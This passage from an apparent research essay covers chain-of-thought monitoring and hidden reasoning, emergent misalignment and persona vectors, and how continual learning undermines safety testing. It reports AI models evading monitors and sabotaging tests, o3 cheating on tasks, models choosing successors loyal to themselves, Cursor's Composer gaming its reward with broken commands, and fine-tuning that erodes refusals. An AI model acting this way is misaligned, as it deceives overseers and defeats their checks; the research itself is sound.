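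Depth suits this purpose because a company can calculate it before spending money on training. But measuring depth alone would have missed much of what changed in Astra. Reinforcement learning doesn't change depth, yet OpenAI saw control over the chain of thought rise during that stage. Redwood therefore has good reason to ask for tests as well.

### What hidden reasoning looks like

Researchers have built small models that reason without words, which gives some idea of what would remain to read. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut. They started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and problems with written solutions. In stages, they replaced the written steps with internal states, so the model fed its final state back in as its next input.

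Coconut, whose reasoning is hidden, solved 97.0% of a set of logic puzzles where looking ahead helps, compared with 77.5% for a version that wrote out its steps. On school mathematics problems, Coconut scored 34.1%, the version that wrote out its steps scored 42.9%, and a version that answered immediately scored 16.5%.

To read a hidden step, researchers can apply the matrix that normally turns a model's last state into scores for possible next words, and see which words score highest. One of Coconut's problems was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. His total is 3 × 3 × 60, which can be worked out by starting with either 3 × 3 or 3 × 60. The first hidden step gave high scores to both 9 and 180, whereas a written solution would have had to choose one of them. The reader therefore gets a list of candidates instead of a sentence, and has to work out how they fit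 together.

In 2025, Zhenyi Shen and colleagues went further with CODI, a method that trained GPT-2 to reason in six hidden steps. The model scored 43.7% on the school problems, almost as high as a version that wrote out its steps (44.1%). They decoded numbers from the hidden steps and compared them with the intermediate results in written solutions. These matched about 97% of the time for one-step problems but only about 75% for three-step problems. A monitor would mainly be needed for much longer reasoning.

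These results probably make hidden reasoning look more readable than it would be in a future system. Both projects trained hidden steps to stand in for written ones, which makes the hidden steps somewhat resemble words. Training that rewarded only correct answers would do less to keep them close to words. A model the size of GPT-2 also can't plan anything sinister, so these experiments test whether researchers can recover a number, which is much easier than noticing an intention.

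Researchers can also easily see reasoning that isn't there. In December 2025, Yuyi Zhang and colleagues interfered with Coconut's hidden steps and found that its answers changed little. They concluded that it was relying on shortcuts in the data. Also in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a popular method for finding meaningful features to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. So decoded reasoning that makes sense is weak evidence until someone has tried the same method on a model that can't be doing that reasoning.

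A system can be easier to read than its design suggests. In "soft thinking", a model feeds a blend of several possible next words back into itself instead of choosing one, which could in principle let it carry several lines of reasoning at once. Junhong Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that models mostly followed the most likely word in the blend and ignored the rest, so an observer could learn most of what mattered by reading that word. But those models had been trained on single words, and training with blends might change how they use the blends.

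### Translating internal activity into text

If a model stopped writing down its reasoning, another program might be able to describe it. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method called natural language autoencoders. One model turns an activation into a passage of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. It doesn't require correct translations of activations, which nobody has.

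The method is based on the idea that a passage must contain information about the activation to support an accurate reconstruction. The translator also starts from plausible guesses about what the model might be thinking, so its early descriptions are at least in ordinary language. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require a true description. With enough training and long enough passages, the two models could develop a code in which words no longer have their ordinary meanings.

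Redwood describes an extreme case in which a developer links hundreds of passes by translating the activation into text after each one and back again before the next. The text would look like a chain of thought, but if the translation were nearly perfect, the system would work like one that passed its activations along directly. Redwood therefore counts such text as opaque, even though a person could read it.

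Translation could still be useful for monitoring. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often understand the hidden numbers DiffusionGemma passes between its drafts. Redwood welcomes such research but doubts that it will fully replace the chain of thought, and expects it to work less well on larger models. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

A chain of thought and a translation of a model's activity call for different kinds of trust. On a hard task, a transformer needs its chain of thought, so researchers can change a step and see whether the answer changes. The model doesn't use the translation, so an error in it would not affect the model's work, and nothing would draw attention to it.

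### Which reading skills would carry over

Researchers could still read the reasoning of a state-space or hybrid model much as they do now, because such models also learn from human text and have to write down long reasoning. Skill at noticing odd phrasing, such as Astra's tendency to describe workarounds as if they were routine, should be as useful with these models as with transformers. With diffusion models, researchers would have to get used to arguments whose end may appear before the beginning.

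Conclusions drawn from what is missing from a chain of thought are less safe. A short chain of thought used to suggest that the task was easy, and a clean one suggested that the model had done nothing wrong. Both inferences have become weaker with Astra. Before concluding anything from an omission, a researcher now has to ask whether the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning. That question applies to any architecture, and depth calculations and tests without a chain of thought can help answer it.

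Comparing reasoning with actions should also carry over. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors with access to Astra's actions did much better than those that read only its reasoning. An agent with entirely hidden reasoning would still leave a record of its actions, although that record alone may not show whether it failed a test on purpose.

Skill at reading prose would help little, at least directly, with a latent reasoner, and possibly not at all with an agent trained only on sensor data, which may have no internal states that correspond to words. If such systems came with translations, experienced readers might even be at a disadvantage, because they are used to fluent text that usually had something to do with how the model reached its answer, and a translation could be just as fluent when it was wrong.

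## Expecting a model to behave like a human character

Anyone who reads a chain of thought for clues about a model's intentions is treating the model as a kind of person. Researchers tend to think of a chatbot as playing a character drawn from human writing. They expect its traits to occur together as they do in people, so a model caught lying about its work seems more likely to lie about other things. They also take a model's kindness in thousands of ordinary conversations as evidence that it will be kind in situations they haven't tested.

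These expectations have worked surprisingly well for a machine that predicts text. The usual explanation is that the model learned its behaviour from people's writing. If so, their success depends on pretraining and hardly at all on attention.

### How a text predictor gets a character

To continue a story, a model has to keep track of what each character wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of Linda, who asks David to recommend her for a job without knowing that David wants it too. Predicting what David will write takes some grasp of ambition and disloyalty. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate an enormous number of such characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, when training rewards an answer, the model becomes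 more like a character who would give it.

This would explain some behaviour that developers probably did not train on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar with references to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover.

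### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen because the results were interesting, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

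A persona offers a natural explanation. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious or at least careless about harm, so training on such code makes the model more like that person. This also explains a later finding that training on the same answers doesn't make the model broadly hostile if the user's request asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

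In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect.

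They also got the effect from reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The reward was only a number, so it carried no traces of a malicious author for the model to copy, as written examples could. The model still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that a hostile character was already available and needed little description. In its chain of thought, the model sometimes took on what it called a "bad boy" persona.

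### Finding the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues then looked for the character in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They took the thousand features that had increased most after training on bad answers and tested which could change the model's behaviour.

The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responded most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed them. It also gave early warning, becoming more active when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's answers still looked normal.

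Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler tool for the same purpose. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers compute a persona vector in the same way as the refusal direction, but from activations with and without a certain trait. For a trait such as "evil", Chen and colleagues got these activations by instructing a model to be evil or to be kind. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also use these vectors to find training examples that would give a model a certain persona, as *Concept Influence* (2026) notes. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites evidence that training on a narrow task changes a model's whole character because changing the persona reduces training error faster than learning only the narrow behaviour.

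Marks and colleagues also describe a direction that tracks how strongly a model is acting as the Assistant. Before post-training, this direction already exists and seems to represent helpful, professional people. This is good evidence that developers find the Assistant's character in the pretrained model instead of building it from nothing. But Marks and colleagues point out that all such evidence may be biased, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, and researchers mostly report what they can interpret.

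### Changing what the model reads

If a model's character comes from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change the character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the material about AI in their training text. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text. For two others, they added invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. The AIs behaved badly in one model's added material and well in the other's.

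They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the last column.

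| Pretraining text | Scenarios in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the good examples helped even in scenarios the documents didn't mention. The difference persisted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

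After post-training, the model pretrained on extra documents about bad AIs did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit a simple account in which models copy their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily remove a behaviour that the model has learned well. The models were also small, and the test was to choose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well. Still, these experiments changed the pretraining text directly, so they are stronger evidence about its role than any study of a finished model.

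### How well the traits hold together

Later work has made emergent misalignment look less like a change of personality. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training each twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, it appeared late enough that stopping earlier would have left a well-behaved model that had learned at least 90% of the task.

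In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. Before any retraining, they used the original model's activations to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the bad training examples. The retrained model's answers tended to be more evil on closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. A model told to play an evil character shows no such pattern. If retraining had made the model adopt an evil character, its answers should have been as evil on distant prompts as on close ones.

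The form of the training examples also mattered. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the effect by about half on average, although the content stayed the same. The direction that represented misalignment after medical training was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (cosine similarity −0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated).

These results are evidence against the idea that any bad training can switch on a single evil character. They are weaker evidence against the idea that pretraining shapes how behaviour spreads, because Li and colleagues measured distances using the model as it was before the bad training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the activations of a purely pretrained model could help predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

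The expectation that traits come in bundles has held up only partly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

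A model that went from deceiving 20% of the time to 60% would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Bad training usually raised several behaviours together, as the bundle intuition predicts. But among pairs of retrained models with the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions but had become noticeably more discriminatory, which a researcher relying on a general impression of the model would have missed.

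Bad training may also damage a model's ability to play any character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before retraining, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less stable. A human villain would normally have firm opinions, so this looks partly like a breakdown with no close human counterpart.

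Attempts to repair a model give the clearest reason to be careful with the inference from kindness. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all of GPT-4o's misaligned answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training, and found that most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1% of the time, and would have seemed fine to anyone who only chatted with it. But when the instructions resembled its insecure-code training, it again gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

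### Byrnes's argument from imitation

Steven Byrnes, whose "brain-like AGI" would learn continually and plan with a world model, thinks people are mostly right to trust their impressions of current chatbots. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* agrees that the kindness of a model such as Claude probably doesn't hide a ruthless plan, but argues that this trust depends on a peculiarity of pretraining and would be badly misplaced in an AI without that peculiarity.

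Unlike human learning, pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to write "a" in that position. A person who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, perhaps because they admire the skateboarder.

Byrnes also imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which is useful to anyone who already wants some. The observer doesn't learn to want what Ahmed wants, or to care whether Ahmed gets it. Byrnes thinks that an AI trained only by reward would observe people in this way. A language model is different because it reproduces what people write, and in doing so it also reproduces the desires and habits behind human behaviour. People who write kindly are seldom planning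 a betrayal, so a model that imitates them seldom is either.

Byrnes supports this with a made-up example that gives a model's chance of writing a correct proof for a difficult mathematical problem after each stage of training. If we count each doubling of the chance as one bit, going from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 bits (log₂ 10⁴⁷).

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained |
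|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Byrnes guesses that pretraining supplies about 156 bits and everything after it about 8, which would make pretraining 95% of the total. He concludes from these figures only that almost all of the improvement comes from pretraining.

The result depends mostly on the first figure, which probably overstates later training's share. An untrained model picks tokens more or less at random, so with 50,000 tokens to choose from, a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ corresponds to a text of about 11 tokens, and a difficult proof is much longer. But many of the bits from pretraining go into spelling, grammar and notation, which have nothing to do with kindness. The calculation is therefore an argument about where a model's skill comes from. Its character may come from somewhere else, and the experiments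 by Tice and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are better evidence on that.

Eight bits are also enough to turn an answer that a model gives once in 300 attempts into one that it gives almost every time. This may be why a few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's manner so much. Pretraining has already made both kind and hostile answers available, so later training has little to create.

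### What happens if reward training grows

Byrnes expects the argument to weaken as developers do more RLVR. RLHF removes grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish a model that is reliably kind from one that is kind only until it has an opportunity to act otherwise, because both give the same answers. RLVR then rewards whatever succeeds, and a model can sometimes succeed by cheating. Byrnes therefore thinks people should worry more about deception if RLVR becomes a large share of training.

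Reward training's share could be larger for a problem so unlike anything in human writing that pretraining leaves the chance of a correct proof at 10⁻²⁰. If reward training, working up through easier problems, still raised that chance to 30%, it would supply about 65 bits, or 39% of the total, and pretraining would supply about 100. Models that do original research could be closer to this case than to Byrnes's example.

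Marks and colleagues also expect that a massive increase in post-training could produce goals that belong to no character. At one extreme of the range they describe, the model is like a neutral simulator, and all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. In between, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention, even though no persona has that goal.

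One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can influence text outside the Assistant's own turns. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between asking a harmless probability question and asking for help with poisoning a city's water. The model gave an 88% chance to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version of the same model gave the two results close to even odds. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle which picture is right.

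They say that the persona model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They present this as an impression, and they work with one company's models. The experiment with o3-mini gives their impression some support, because hostile personas appeared in a model trained by reward. But that training was brief and began from a model that already had a character. On the other hand, o3 sometimes cheated on METR's tasks even though it could tell what the user wanted. People do this too, so cheating alone doesn't show that the model has lost its character.

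### Beyond transformers

Nobody seems to have published a clean test of emergent misalignment or persona vectors in a model without attention. The closest test is in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, which included Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid that uses state-space layers. Bad training hardly affected this model, whose average score was 0.001, compared with 0.565 for the most affected model.

This result does not establish that state-space models have more stable characters. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In this model, they added nothing to the state-space parts of 48 of the 64 layers, so the training may have been able to change less of the model's behavior. The next most resistant model, Gemma-4-31B, was also one of the two newest, and newer models may resist such training for other reasons. Costa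 and Vicente did find the effect in Qwen3.5, an earlier and much larger member of the same family. Its alignment score fell from 88.8 out of 100 to 53.5 after training on insecure code, but only to 83.5 after training on secure code.

Some indirect evidence suggests that persona vectors would work without attention. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that adjusting internal activity improved the benchmark scores of seven state-space models by about 8% on average, though it didn't measure character. Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal direction also worked in Falcon-Mamba. A direction for flattery or malice would probably carry over in the same way between models trained on similar text, and testing this would not be expensive.

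### Which successors would still have a character

The usual reply to Byrnes is that many possible successors would still learn from human writing. Hybrids and diffusion models do, and so would a continual learner that started as a language model. Byrnes's argument gives no reason to expect that a change of architecture alone would make these systems lose their human-like character, though a character that can change during use raises its own problems. The forum post *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* counts it as good luck that language models absorb human values long before they are capable enough to be dangerous, and that developers can talk to them while training them. A successor still pretrained on text would keep those advantages.

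Marks and colleagues name some conditions that might weaken the character even then. Today's post-training mostly trains models to say things that a helpful person might say, so adapting an existing persona is the easiest way to do well. That may not hold for a system trained to interpret industrial sensors or genetic data, or to run equipment in hundreds of factories at once, because human writing contains few characters who do such things. An agent that had learned only from reward and its own experience would have no human characters to draw on.

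Another reply is that researchers can repeat the experiments. Given a new system and some way to train it, they could teach it one narrow kind of bad behaviour and see how far that behaviour spreads. The eight questions would be useless for an agent that doesn't converse, and a personality test that predicts how a chatbot behaves might predict nothing about a different kind of system. The design of the experiments should carry over better. For nearly every dataset, Domingues and colleagues also trained a matching model on the same prompts with good answers, so they could separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of retraining. Researchers could similarly train one robot to damage one kind of object and an identical robot to handle the same objects carefully, and compare how the two treat things that neither has seen before.

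## Testing a system that keeps learning

Comparing two robots this way is informative only if neither learns anything else during the comparison. Current language models meet that condition because their weights stay fixed after release, and researchers rely on this so often that they seldom mention it. If models kept learning in use, several common assumptions about testing would fail at once.

### What fixed weights let researchers assume

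Developers test a model before release and publish the results in a document called a model card or system card. If the model keeps learning after release, the results describe an earlier version of it rather than the one readers will use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model gradually collects benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one particular set of weights.

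Researchers also expect training to end before release, with safety training close to the end. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post from June 2026, calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety work. Safety training would lose that advantage if the model learned from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that a network stores its safety training in the same weights as its skills, so learning that overwrites old skills could overwrite refusals too. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text would also be less effective, because the model might encounter it later.

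Copies of a current model behave alike, so a fault that one researcher finds is in every copy, and one fix works for all of them. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025 and 2026), the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan suggests imagining that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. That would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day. A fault in one bank's model might be missing from all the others or present in half of them, and researchers would have to check the other models to find out.

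Reviewers also assume that they can judge a sample of a model's outputs in isolation. If the weights are fixed, the conversation contains everything that has influenced the answer since release. But a model that has spent months learning a company's business may give an answer for good or bad reasons that the reviewer knows nothing about.

### Notes, retraining and constant updates

How badly these expectations fail depends on how the system learns.

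| How the system learns | What changes | When developers can test it | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | text that the model reads again later | at any time, but the notes keep growing | common in chatbots and agents |
| Periodic retraining | weights, in batches | before each new version | common, usually over weeks or months |
| Constant weight updates | weights, during use | no natural pause | mostly research prototypes |

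Most memory features in current products store notes. In comments on Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), readers concluded that ChatGPT's memory works this way because it either recalled a fact from another conversation or didn't. A change to the weights would probably have produced vaguer recall.

The coding company Cursor has shortened the retraining cycle to about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer, the model behind its coding tool. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a trial, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies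 fell by 3.13%. Each cycle still includes testing, but no team can repeat a long safety review several times a day, so the tests have to be quick and automatic.

Constant weight updates are further from use. Google's Hope and sleep methods and the method in *In-Cell Learning* are all prototypes. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model has as much knowledge of a company as an employee of several years. But the forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

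### How small risks add up

Suppose that each update has a 0.1% chance of breaking some safety property, such as a model's refusal to help with poisons, and that the updates are independent. The property survives *n* updates with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one break in 1,000 updates is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. At one update every five hours, that would take about seven months. To keep the total risk below 5%, the developer would need a risk of roughly one in 20,000 per update. It would be hard to show that a method is this safe. Even to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, a developer would have to see about 3,000 updates in a row without a break.

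Real updates depend on one another, because each one starts from the last and often learns from the same users. This can lower or raise the total risk. Suppose one company in ten has data that gives each update a 1% chance of breaking the property, and the others have no risk. The average risk is still 0.1% per update. But after 1,000 updates, nearly all the companies with risky data have a broken model, and they make up only about 10% of all companies. A developer that tested a few companies' models could easily miss the problem.

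Drift is harder to catch because no single update breaks anything. If each update lowered a model's refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points, a test that compared each version with the previous one would probably miss the change, but after 1,000 updates the rate would be 50 points lower. Developers could catch this by also comparing each version with the original release.

Some updates also damage safety more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the training examples with the largest gradients, which changed the weights most, reduced safety most and pulled models back towards their pretrained behaviour. Examples with moderate gradients taught the task with little loss of safety. Two updates with the same number of examples could therefore carry quite different risks.

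### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Researchers can already study how later training affects safety, because companies let customers train models further on their own data. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues reported that training on harmless, widely used datasets could unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour. Chan regards such training as a weak form of continual learning and gives a more extreme example, credited to Jack Morris, in which training on a small collection of web text turned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, back into something like a purely pretrained model.

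*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites 2024 work by He and colleagues, who found that training a model on harmless examples reduced its safety when the examples were chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, as measured by the model's activations or gradients. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for three models that take sound as input. After training on harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from below 10% to as high as 87.12%. The kind of similarity that reduced safety most depended on the design of the encoder, the component that turns sound into numbers, so experience with one design may not show which data are risky for another.

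These are close to worst cases, since the researchers searched for damaging data. A company that retrains automatically on whatever its users do would not seek out such data, but it might not check closely enough to exclude it.

A model may still recognise harm after its refusals weaken. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that simple detectors can still identify harmful requests from a model's internal activity after fine-tuning on harmless data has damaged its refusals. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. If the finding holds widely, developers might be able to monitor a changing model's internal activity even as its refusals degrade.

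### Agents that change through their notes

Notes can change a system's behaviour a great deal without any change to its weights, so the old expectations about testing may not hold even if notes can replace weight updates, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. They then asked it for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, while successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions raised refusals only to 66.9%.

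In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored its conversations and the ratings it received. Its safety stayed about the same for 60 rounds and then dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning. The experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, but it tracked one model on only ten test questions, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

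Safety declined more gradually in agents and models that retrained themselves. Shao and colleagues tested models that learned by inventing and solving coding tasks, and found that safety fell steadily over 200 training steps. Those models had only been pretrained beforehand, so they had less safety behaviour to lose than a finished assistant. But a Llama model that had already been post-trained also became less safe after learning from tasks it had generated. An agent for operating computers stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

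An agent with memory can change over time for reasons unrelated to its memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. The agent's violations, such as leaking private information, accumulated over time. An agent with no memory showed the same trend, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron approached its collapse in 2001.

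They therefore saved copies of an agent's memory at intervals and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, which they also ran without memory. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had stored. If 12 of the 40 requests met these conditions, the failure rate would be 0.3.

In simulated medical and university offices, the failure rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for several agents that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 for one that relied on recent messages. The researchers deliberately included requests likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't estimate everyday failure rates. The upward trend mostly persisted when they shuffled the messages, which suggests that the agents' behaviour depended more on what they had stored than on the order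 in which they received it.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work inside a user's computer, after filling their memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes. More notes led to more exposed passwords and keys in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4 failed on 10% of the 20 tasks on one platform and reached 30% on the other, so its result on one platform would have been a poor predictor of its result on the other. The notes were unrelated to the tasks, so the coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* may have become less safe partly because it had more to read, regardless of what its notes said.

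Accumulated notes can also make an agent less competent. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) let four models manage their own memory with few restrictions. Each became more accurate than it had been without memory, reached a peak and then declined. By step 400, GLM 5.2 had fallen back to its starting accuracy, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was doing worse than it had without memory. A test near the peak would have overstated how well the models later performed for users.

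### Chan's account of what breaks and what might still work

In a talk first given at a 2025 conference on lifelong learning, Chan argues that much of AI evaluation and alignment depends on a static model. Safety reports, which regulators now expect, are the obvious example. RLHF and related methods are another, because this stage of training is too large and expensive for developers to repeat after every update.

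Chan is more hopeful about classifiers that run while people use the model. Some of these are probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. Probes can work about as well as a separate language model while using a fraction of the compute. The finding that harm remains detectable after refusals weaken is encouraging. But training can also change the activity a probe reads, so developers would have to keep checking that the probe still worked.

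Chan's other candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system is consistent instead of comparing its answers with known correct ones. Let *M*(*x*) be the system's response to a situation *x*, and let *f* change the situation in a way that shouldn't affect the response. The system passes if *M*(*f*(*x*)) = *M*(*x*). For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. If the laws change in 2030, the correct behaviour changes but the test stays the same. A car that drove equally badly by day and by night would also pass, so someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is good.

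Nobody had applied either method to continual learning when Chan gave the talk, and Chan doubted they would be enough. A model that keeps learning may also adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results influence its training. Its scores could then rise while its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same or got worse.

The talk ends more optimistically, with the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes beliefs at the edge, such as where the office printer is, but seldom changes central ones, such as the rules of logic. If a continual learner kept its values near the centre, it could learn a lot without losing them. Chan thinks existing methods for preventing catastrophic forgetting, such as replaying old training data and protecting important weights, might help. Even if these methods kept the values stable, developers would still have to make sure they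 were the right ones.

### When reward keeps correcting the agent

Continual learning might also make a familiar worry, goal misgeneralization, less important. This happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. If the model's weights are fixed, the mistake lasts until somebody retrains it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that researchers who are used to training a model and then deploying it apply this worry too broadly to agents that keep learning from reward.

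Byrnes's agent chooses plans using a learned estimate of how much reward each will bring. This estimate can be badly wrong for a new kind of plan, but the actual reward corrects it once the agent carries out the plan. Suppose a cleaning robot wrongly expects a reward for throwing away a pile of papers. It throws them away, receives a penalty and leaves the next pile alone, but the first pile is lost.

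Correction comes too late for some acts, such as an agent editing its own reward function or copying itself out of the developer's control. An agent also can't be corrected by an experience it avoids. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. If Byrnes is right, testers should spend less time on new situations in general and more on irreversible acts and whatever the agent avoids.

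This argument holds only if the system keeps receiving a reward that is roughly right. The customer-service agent received continual feedback, but that feedback taught it to give away refunds. Byrnes treats a faulty reward as a separate problem, but a developer would have to deal with both problems in the same system.

Cursor's experience with its Composer model suggests what avoidance might look like in practice. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor was leaving attempts with broken commands out of the training data. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward, and also began counting broken commands as failures.

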